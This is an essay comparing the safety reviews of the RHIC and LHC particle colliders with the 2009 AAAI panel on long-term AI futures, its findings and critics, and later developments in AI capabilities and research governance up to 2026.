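CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, expected similar questions about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Before the machine was ready, its management asked six physicists for a report. Five worked at institutions in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany, and one worked at CERN. Their report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), found "no basis for any conceivable threat", a phrase Physics World quoted when CERN published its next review.

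By then, advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders of the period could not make black holes, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes. If space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity might become strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to produce microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to vanish almost instantly through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are thought to evaporate. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and two theorists had suggested in 2001 using colliders to test for it. Critics reasonably asked why the safety of the experiment should depend on a prediction that the experiment might test.

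CERN's management commissioned a new review as the start-up approached and public worry grew. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth came from the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. The president of the CERN Council, which represents the member governments, then asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. A panel of five, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, endorsed the review. All 20 members of the committee agreed, according to CERN Courier.

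This second opinion was less independent than it sounds. One of the five panellists, Peter Braun-Munzinger, had co-written the research behind much of the reviewers' case against strangelets. He was unlikely to doubt that research, though he was well qualified to judge it. Nobody on the panel specialised in risk analysis or public policy.

### What cosmic rays have already tested

The reviewers argued mainly that similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays are particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, that strike the Earth and other bodies, and the most energetic have far more energy than any particle a collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, they should already have destroyed the objects they hit.

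*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the LHC's collisions with those caused by cosmic rays. The LHC was designed to collide protons with an energy of 7 trillion electronvolts each. A cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to produce an equally energetic collision with a stationary proton, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. About 250,000 cosmic rays with at least that energy hit the Earth every second. That makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions over 4.5 billion years, whereas about 10¹⁷ were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its working life. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, about a billion.

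These figures assume the cosmic rays are single protons. If they were heavier nuclei, each proton would carry a fraction of the energy, and the totals would fall by a factor roughly equal to the number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. Even if they were all iron nuclei, which have 56, the Earth would have survived the equivalent of well over a thousand LHC programmes.

The Brookhaven panel used the Moon's survival as evidence that RHIC's heavy-nucleus collisions were safe, because the Moon has no atmosphere and has plenty of iron on its surface. The panel estimated that iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at energies matching those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The comparison was imperfect, since RHIC used gold rather than iron and reached higher energies.

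The cosmic-ray argument works best against vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum would spread wherever it formed and however fast it was moving. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable heavy-nucleus collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing the number of collisions planned at RHIC by that figure gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

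### Why slow black holes needed another argument

For black holes and strangelets, however, the speed of the object created matters. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything the collision creates keeps moving fast. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so their product may be almost at rest. A dangerous object made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass straight through the Earth, while the same object made at the LHC might stay inside it.

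In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined this gap by supposing that Hawking was wrong and the black holes were stable. If such a black hole had an electric charge, it would lose energy to the surrounding matter. The Earth could stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop much heavier ones. Both have survived, which rules out danger from charged black holes. But a neutral one would interact only through gravity and hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it.

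White dwarfs are burnt-out stars that pack about as much mass as the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. If dangerous neutral black holes were possible, cosmic rays would produce them on white dwarfs, where the dense matter would stop them, and they would then consume the star from within. In one scenario, with a single large extra dimension, a white dwarf would last only a few thousand years. But astronomers have found many that are more than a billion years old.

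Black holes that grow too slowly to destroy white dwarfs would also grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. The growth rate depends on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do the Earth serious harm. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that we can see. Since the two ranges overlap, no dangerous case is left. Giddings and Mangano also made both calculations pessimistic by assuming the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star.

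Neutron stars, which are even denser, provided further evidence, because a black hole that reached the core of one would consume it quickly on astronomical timescales. That argument depended on less certain assumptions about what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of.

The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* accepted the white-dwarf argument for the LHC but warned that it would need more work for much more powerful colliders. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) did some of this work by applying the argument to a proposed 100 TeV collider. It found that, with two extra dimensions, a white dwarf would be sure to trap a black hole only if gravity became strong below about 7.3 TeV. The argument that the LHC is safe therefore does not automatically cover more powerful colliders.

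### Kent's objection to the early risk limits

The most effective critic of the Brookhaven review was also a physicist, Adrian Kent of Cambridge, who studies the foundations of quantum theory. CERN supported him financially while he worked on his critique. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) left aside the theoretical case against strangelets, which he said most physicists found convincing. He asked whether the evidence from the Moon and stars was reassuring by itself, as the reviewers had first suggested.

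A separate team that included Alvaro De Rújula of CERN had used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven panel's revised paper, about 1 in 100,000, corresponds to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He added that these figures were upper limits, not estimates, and that the real risk was zero if current theory was right.

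The first version of the Brookhaven paper had been worse. It described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of disaster as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested how this mistake might have arisen. The Moon's survival rules out a large risk at RHIC, but it is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would still be far too high. If disaster at RHIC were certain, then on the panel's cautious assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one on average, and there would have been a 37 per cent chance that they made none.

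The panel withdrew the phrase after Kent's criticism. In the revised paper, they wrote that they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable and that they ultimately relied on theory. They had corrected the scientific record properly, but the correction was poorly conveyed to the public. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original arguments, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

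For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the annual risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole human population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would make it about ten million times stricter. Kent wanted people with no stake in the experiments to help set such limits in advance. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he described having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws.

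De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. That is a weak reply, since risk analysts ordinarily weigh a risk by the size of the harm. The Brookhaven reviewers gave a better reply when they pointed out that anyone can defeat a limit based on the Moon by inventing strangelets with suitably odd properties, but this does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Some people at both laboratories also considered an "asteroid test", under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an impact. Kent objected that an industry is not entitled to kill 10,000 people a year just because they would eventually die of natural causes.

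### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general problem. Experts who calculate a very small risk have calculated it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The first part is the risk if the experts are right, and the second is the risk if they have made a mistake.

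Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, so there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

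The table keeps the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and varies the other two numbers. The first row is the example from the paper.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

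The second row shows that an extremely small probability may add nothing, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received close scrutiny, although the rate may be lower in physics. The exploding-star calculation had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole calculation about a 0.3 per cent chance of error. Kent's own paper misstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two, though this did not affect his conclusion. He did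 not correct it until 2015, after Johnson queried the figure.

The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if collisions destroyed most planets, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. Their corrected calculation still gave a risk below one in a trillion a year.

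The formula is not in dispute, but nobody has a good number for the risk if the argument is flawed. The last two rows of the table show that if this risk is small enough, the possibility of error hardly matters. Even if the white-dwarf calculation were wrong, a stable black hole would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, a failure of Hawking's theory and some way for the black hole to lose its charge. Most physicists would probably put the chance of all that far below 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues reply that such confidence itself needs an argument. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume this without further work, and wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to do that work.

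They also answered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. No one knows of a way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause disaster. Colliders are a harder case because physicists had described possible ways a collider could cause disaster, then given strong reasons to reject them.

The best protection against a flawed safety argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for taking this approach by including the white-dwarf argument in case the theory of evaporation was wrong. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both arguments share a mistaken assumption, the chance that both fail is at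 least 1 in 10,000.

### The lawsuit

In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They sued CERN, the US Department of Energy and other American supporters of the project. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September because, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*, the court lacked jurisdiction over a machine on the Swiss-French border.

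An appeals court also ruled against Wagner in August 2010. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle him to sue. They added, in a passage quoted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it, so the destruction of the Earth that Wagner feared was "in no way attributable" to the US government's failure to write an environmental impact statement. Neither ruling was a finding that the collider was safe.

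### Good and bad reasons to feel reassured

The reviews did not delay either machine. RHIC began its experiments in 2000, and CERN sent the first beam around the LHC in September 2008. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports that searches at the LHC have found no microscopic black holes. The machines' safe operation is weak evidence about the quality of the reviews, because if the danger was never real, the machines would have run safely even after a careless review.

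The arguments did improve, however, and in public. The Brookhaven reviewers dropped a claim they could not defend. CERN's first reviewers had relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, and five years later Giddings and Mangano worked out what would happen if they did not. Data from RHIC also strengthened the case against strangelets, which are cold, loosely bound lumps of strange matter. The data showed that particles emerge from RHIC's collisions as if from a source at more than a trillion degrees, where a strangelet would be about as likely to form as an ice cube in a furnace. Ellis and colleagues promised to check this description against the first thousand heavy-nucleus collisions at the LHC.

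Outside criticism probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because physicists had their own reasons to study black holes. Kent (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that in 2000 many colleagues resisted even the idea of weighing a risk by its consequences. He credits existential risk researchers with changing this, and thinks CERN's early arguments would meet "much more formidable resistance today".

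The collider reviews were well founded mainly because outsiders could check them. A sceptic could count cosmic rays or look up the ages of white dwarfs without trusting CERN. An assurance that experts feel comfortable, like the one the AAAI panel on artificial intelligence proposed to give the public in 2009, cannot be checked in this way. Giddings and Mangano also deserve credit for reporting a flaw in their own side's favourite argument. They showed that the Earth's survival, which most readers would have accepted as evidence of safety, proved nothing about neutral black holes, and they looked for better evidence.

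The reviews were less useful for deciding whether to run the machines. The laboratories had already spent years building the colliders, and they chose the reviewers, nearly all of whom were physicists. No reviewer said in advance how large a risk would be enough to keep a collider switched off.

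## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's best-known scientific society, set up a panel of leading AI researchers on its own initiative. In 2009 the panel concluded that the most extreme fears about their field were unlikely to come true. The physicists who reviewed particle colliders had published the calculations behind their own reassurance, but the AI panel published almost none of its reasoning.

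### Why the society took up the question

The fear at the centre of the review goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a more capable successor, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the name "Singularity" for such an event, and Ray Kurzweil declared in a 2005 best-seller that it was near.

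Most AI researchers took little interest. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), AAAI had given almost no attention to the social effects of its members' work before it elected Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, as president in 2007. Horvitz had known Good, who called many of his own ideas "partly baked". It struck Horvitz that people outside the field now treated one of those ideas as a kind of Bible. He told the magazine that even someone who found these scenarios crazy might usefully ask whether scientists could do anything to prevent a bad outcome.

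He gave a more defensive reason in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He said AI scientists would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement because technology enthusiasts and people afraid of intelligent machines were becoming so vocal. He compared the enthusiasts' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. He seems to have wanted both to investigate the danger and to answer a popular movement he already distrusted.

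### Twenty-five experts and a private meeting

Horvitz commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Nearly all were AI researchers, and five were past or serving presidents of AAAI. Margaret Boden, who wrote about the philosophy of mind as well as AI, and Edwina Rissland, who worked on AI and law, came closest to bringing in another discipline. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, remarked that nobody from the machine ethics community took part. They had an interest in the matter, having just written a book on building machines that can make moral decisions.

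The members divided into three subgroups and talked by email and telephone for several months before meeting at Asilomar in late February 2009. AAAI's web page lists 19 attendees and dates the meeting to 21–22 February, although The New York Times gave 25 February. The meeting was private, unlike the 1975 conference, which journalists had attended. The public first heard about it in detail in July, when the chairs and six other members gave a one-hour briefing at a large AI conference in Pasadena, according to the programme in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

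The New York Times then ran a front-page story that described the researchers as "impressed and alarmed" by recent advances. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought the story read a bit like bad science fiction. The chairs' report, published in August, was much calmer in tone.

### What the panel had to consider and what it published

Under their terms of reference, Horvitz, Selman and their colleagues were to consider machines that might match or surpass human intelligence, respond to fears that people would lose control of them, and discuss what to do in advance. They were also to weigh the value of research guidelines and of policies to constrain autonomous systems. The table compares these tasks with the interim report of August 2009.

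| Task in the terms of reference | Content of the interim report |
|---|---|
| Consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes | Several kinds of application and misuse, but no dates or probabilities |
| Respond to fears about loss of human control | Overall scepticism, with a call for research on verifying complex systems |
| Weigh the value of guidelines for research | No guidelines, and no view on whether the field needs any |
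| Weigh policies to constrain autonomous systems | A mention that members had reviewed existing work, but no proposed policy |
| Consider legal, ethical and economic issues | Questions about liability and human-like machines, but little on economics |

Two subgroups' names changed during the study. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired a group called "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", but the interim report omits "Guidelines" from the name. Milind Tambe's group on "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing" became a subgroup on "Shorter-Term Challenges". The chairs did not explain the changes, which may have been simple editing, but both new names fit a report that proposes no rules and makes no forecasts.

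The panel had not promised to write guidelines, and its members could reasonably have decided that AI did not need any, but the interim report records no such decision. In July, The New York Times had mentioned one possible restriction, doing some research in a high-security laboratory. This would have been AI's version of the containment that molecular biologists adopted in 1975. The text that the chairs published a month later does not mention the idea.

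### The three subgroups' findings

McAllester's subgroup reviewed the literature on the intelligence explosion and on rules for autonomous machines. Its members thought the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary benefits and problems of AI. In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman describe overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

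The same subgroup asked for two kinds of research, which suggests that its members did not consider the question settled. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" that distinguished between kinds of accelerating machine intelligence, so that researchers could study how likely and how dangerous each one was. Members also felt it would be valuable to have better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do.

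Testing a traffic-light controller means running it many times and watching for mistakes, while verifying it means proving mathematically that no sequence of inputs can turn all the lights green at once. The proof depends on an exact description of the controller and of everything that can happen to it, which is hard to write for a machine that learns and works among people. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the panel reviewed methods that might count as formal versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He thought much work remained, including on whether a system could detect that it lacked the knowledge to act and then ask a person for help.

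The subgroup on shorter-term challenges favoured more work on using AI to protect privacy, on machines that explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on the smooth transfer of control between machines and people. Horvitz later illustrated the problem of transferring control with China Airlines flight 006, a jumbo jet that went into a dive in 1985 after its captain switched off the autopilot.

This subgroup also gave the panel's most specific warning, that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about individuals and organisations over a long period and then did costly damage, perhaps in secret. The chairs knew of no such attempt, but the panel wanted research on computer security, cryptography and intrusion detection to begin before there was evidence of one. According to The New York Times, members had also discussed what a criminal could do with a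 synthetic voice that passed for human.

David Waltz's subgroup on ethics and law considered who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. It also discussed systems that might advise on medical treatment or choose targets for weapons, and how people would be affected by machines that appeared to care about them. It mainly recommended deeper research involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, few of whom were on the panel.

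The meeting changed at least one member's attitude. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic and left wanting to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting. The change concerned privacy, however, and Mitchell did not say he would do his own research differently.

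### The final report

The panel seems never to have published a final report. In July 2009 The New York Times reported that one was expected by the end of the year, and in August the chairs called their text an interim report. By December the date had slipped to 2010, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Haywire robots no longer just plot devices* (2009). Horvitz told the paper that the panel would recommend machines that could explain their reasoning to humans and more research on how people react psychologically to robots. Both ideas were already in the interim report.

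A book of essays on the singularity reprinted the interim report in 2012, and the abstract still described the final report as not yet issued, though the editors may have copied that sentence from 2009. In 2014 Horvitz referred readers of his account of the study to AAAI's web page. In 2026 that page has the chairs' report, the slides from the Pasadena briefing and a link to the newspaper story, but no final report.

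Outsiders know little about how the panel reached its views. The interim report doesn't record a vote, how many members disagreed, or the reasons for the "overall comfort" that the panel proposed to explain to the public.

### Why the chairs thought 1975 was different

Horvitz and Selman say they chose Asilomar primarily because it is a "fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though they also liked the symbolism. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975.

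They thought the resemblance ended there. In 1975 molecular biologists had urgent decisions to make, because a powerful technique had just appeared and they had paused some experiments. AI researchers had not paused any work, and the chairs described the field's progress as "relatively graceful". AI scientists often found the pace disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as examples.

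Selman's *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, adds a more practical difference. Recombinant DNA experiments posed an immediate possible risk to laboratory staff and the public, and physical containment was a significant step towards controlling it. AI researchers had no similar barrier to adopt. Selman thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, since the methods that guide a drone also guide a driverless car. He considered built-in safeguards more promising, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI program that monitors it while it runs.

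These differences explain why the panel did not call for a pause, but not why there were no other rules. Researchers can record what a system does, or test it in isolation, without stopping work. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference, also saw a reason to act before a crisis. He told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public early, because once the sides become entrenched, as happened with genetically modified food, "people talk right past each other".

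### Critics inside and outside the panel

One later reader of the interim report complained of finding nothing from the panel to justify its position. The complaint is fair. The interim report recommends sharing the rationale for the scientists' comfort, but the closest it comes to giving one is a remark, in the passage about 1975, that AI had progressed slowly. The New Yorker later listed some reasons to doubt that there would be an intelligence explosion: nobody fully understood what intelligence was or whether it had an upper limit, and software that rewrote itself might cripple itself. These are good reasons to be unsure, but they don't show that an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

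Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010) that reassurance would discourage people from preparing. He accepted that people might well keep control of intelligent machines but worried about which people would, a concern that a survey of how worried scientists were about runaway machines would not have addressed. He thought machines far more intelligent than humans would probably exist within the lifetime of children already born, and that they could put huge numbers of people out of work or give dictators unbeatable robot armies. He wanted a public debate, followed by regulations and treaties.

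The 2012 book printed two comments alongside Horvitz and Selman's report. Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at having waited so long for a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, gave deep learning as an example of promising work, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, who had done much to popularize the idea of the singularity, was milder. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, since more and more people would join the effort anyway.

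The most telling disagreement came from McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control. Fortnow (2009) reports in *The Singularity* a conversation in which McAllester said that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself, then use the improvement to improve itself again. Fortnow did not believe this would ever happen.

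That autumn McAllester put the chance of a singularity at 10 per cent within 25 years and 90 per cent within 75. He also called it an "incredibly dangerous scenario" in a newspaper interview quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Years later he told The New Yorker that he was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for fifty years, because it felt like hubris. A 1 per cent chance of disaster is half a million times the limit of 2 in 100 million that Adrian Kent considered too high for the Brookhaven collider. The phrase "low likelihood" could describe either figure, since it gave no number or period.

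A reader of the interim report would not guess that McAllester, who headed the relevant subgroup, held such views. He may have changed his mind after the meeting or accepted the text as a fair summary of what most members thought. Either way, the public would have learned more from a short statement of his position than from the word "overall".

### What the evidence supported in 2009

The panel's defenders can point out that AI in 2009 was not very capable. According to Selman's slides, machines could hardly see or hear, so researchers had mostly written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that some other system would supply a description of the world. Even Stanley, the car with which panel member Sebastian Thrun's team won a driverless race across the desert in 2005, in his words "drove around 'blind'". No programmer had written code that could substantially improve itself,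 and The New Yorker reported that this was still true in 2015. An expert who knew these limits had good reason to think that an intelligence explosion was not close.

According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, both sceptics and people worried about AI agreed that the field was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that demands to ban AI research were foolish. McAllester expected the first generally intelligent machines to be safe, and thought researchers could use them to test ways of controlling later ones. A pause in 2009 would have stopped much useful research without removing any known danger.

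Selman's later recollection only partly supports this defence. He told The New Yorker that the mood at Asilomar had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". The evidence supported only the narrower claim that it would not happen soon. The difference mattered because the panel was supposed to look beyond the next few years. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. Someone who accepts a range that wide can reasonably decline to panic, but has no basis for reassuring the public about the long term.

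The experts were also poor at predicting their own field. Selman reports that within about five years, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because machines were starting to see and hear. Much of this improvement came from neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Their core ideas dated from the 1980s, but many researchers had abandoned them. The networks had needed far more data and computing power than researchers had given them at the time, and Selman notes that nobody had predicted their success. In a 2014 survey, also described in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, researchers on average gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, although people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply.

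The panellists knew better than anyone what their programs could not do in 2009. They could infer much less from this about how quickly the programs would improve, and the panel published nothing on that question.

### The panel's judgements in late 2026

As of late 2026, the description of AI as a field of gradual and rather disappointing progress is badly out of date. People converse with computers every day, so McAllester's first milestone has been reached. AI systems also do much of the work of building new AI systems, which is the first step in Good's argument.

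METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months for mainly software tasks, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have since reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

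Good's argument also requires improvements to speed up further improvement, and the evidence on that is mixed. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

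The two statements may be compatible, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model while other parts of the work, such as running large experiments, set the overall pace. To tell whether an explosion has begun, researchers would need to agree on what counts as one. It might mean that machines write most of the code, that they work without human direction, or that each generation takes less time to build than the one before. Some members of the 2009 panel had asked for this kind of definition, which was among their most useful suggestions.

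The scepticism about an intelligence explosion has therefore not been refuted, but it is much harder to defend as a reason for comfort. No large-scale loss of control has happened in the seventeen years since the panel. That is consistent with the panel's view, but also with McAllester's, because he gave the singularity only a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2034.

The warning about criminals has held up much better. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of these breaches are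 thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026).

These attacks are less exotic than the software the panel imagined, which would study its victims patiently and learn from experience. The British agency said the attacks used existing methods made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But the panel had identified the right danger well before there was any evidence of it, and had recommended work on defences, though without saying who should do that work or pay for it.

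## What AI's societies and conferences did next

The 2009 panel produced no rules, but it led to more reviews. The people who started two later projects, a Stanford University study meant to last a century and a 2015 paper on research priorities, traced their work back to it. Over the next decade, AI researchers also signed principles, made certain statements compulsory in research papers and surveyed their colleagues. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to act.

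### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz, who had commissioned the panel as AAAI's president, wrote in 2014 that many of the questions it raised were too big for a single study. He wanted a programme that would keep returning to them and thought a university would be its most stable host. Stanford accepted his proposal that June.

A standing committee with changing membership runs the Study. Every five years the committee recruits a panel, which works for about a year and then publishes a report with recommendations. This design corrects one fault of the 2009 panel, which seems never to have published a final report. But nobody is responsible for carrying out the recommendations.

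Horvitz's memo lists eighteen topics, from criminal uses of AI to the philosophy of mind. He asked how well researchers had predicted AI's progress in the past, a question on which the 2009 panel had published nothing. He also expected the harm from delays in adopting useful AI, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced. He thought studies of loss of control could reduce anxiety, either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by suggesting how to make them less likely. He also asked how premature or mistaken anxiety might slow or stop important research. Like the 2009 panel, he saw public fear as partly a problem in itself.

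The first report appeared in September 2016. A panel under Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin imagined how AI might affect a typical North American city in 2030, and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. The panel recommended more technical expertise in government and more money for research on AI's social effects. It also advised against trying to regulate AI in general, because the risks differ so much from one use to another. The second report, in 2021, came from a panel under Michael Littman of Brown University and was more worried in tone. This panel warned about disinformation, discrimination and too much faith in automated decisions.

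The Study's most visible product is information. The AI Index, an annual collection of statistics that journalists and officials often use, began as one of its projects in 2017. Governments hired more AI specialists after 2016, as the first panel had recommended, but a commercial boom and competition with China gave them strong reasons to do so anyway. Neither report set a limit that a researcher could break, so the Study has not been tested by a violation.

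### The research priorities of 2015

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) describe *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a "natural continuation" of the 2009 panel and similar efforts. They drafted it with help from people who attended a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and published it that year in AAAI's magazine. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it.

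The paper explains why anyone should study a danger that most experts think remote, a question the 2009 panel had left open. Estimates of the chance that AI will surpass people at most mental tasks vary widely, but few researchers would confidently call it negligible. Russell and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They compare a modest investment in safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. A researcher who accepts this argument can share the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and still want someone to work on the problem.

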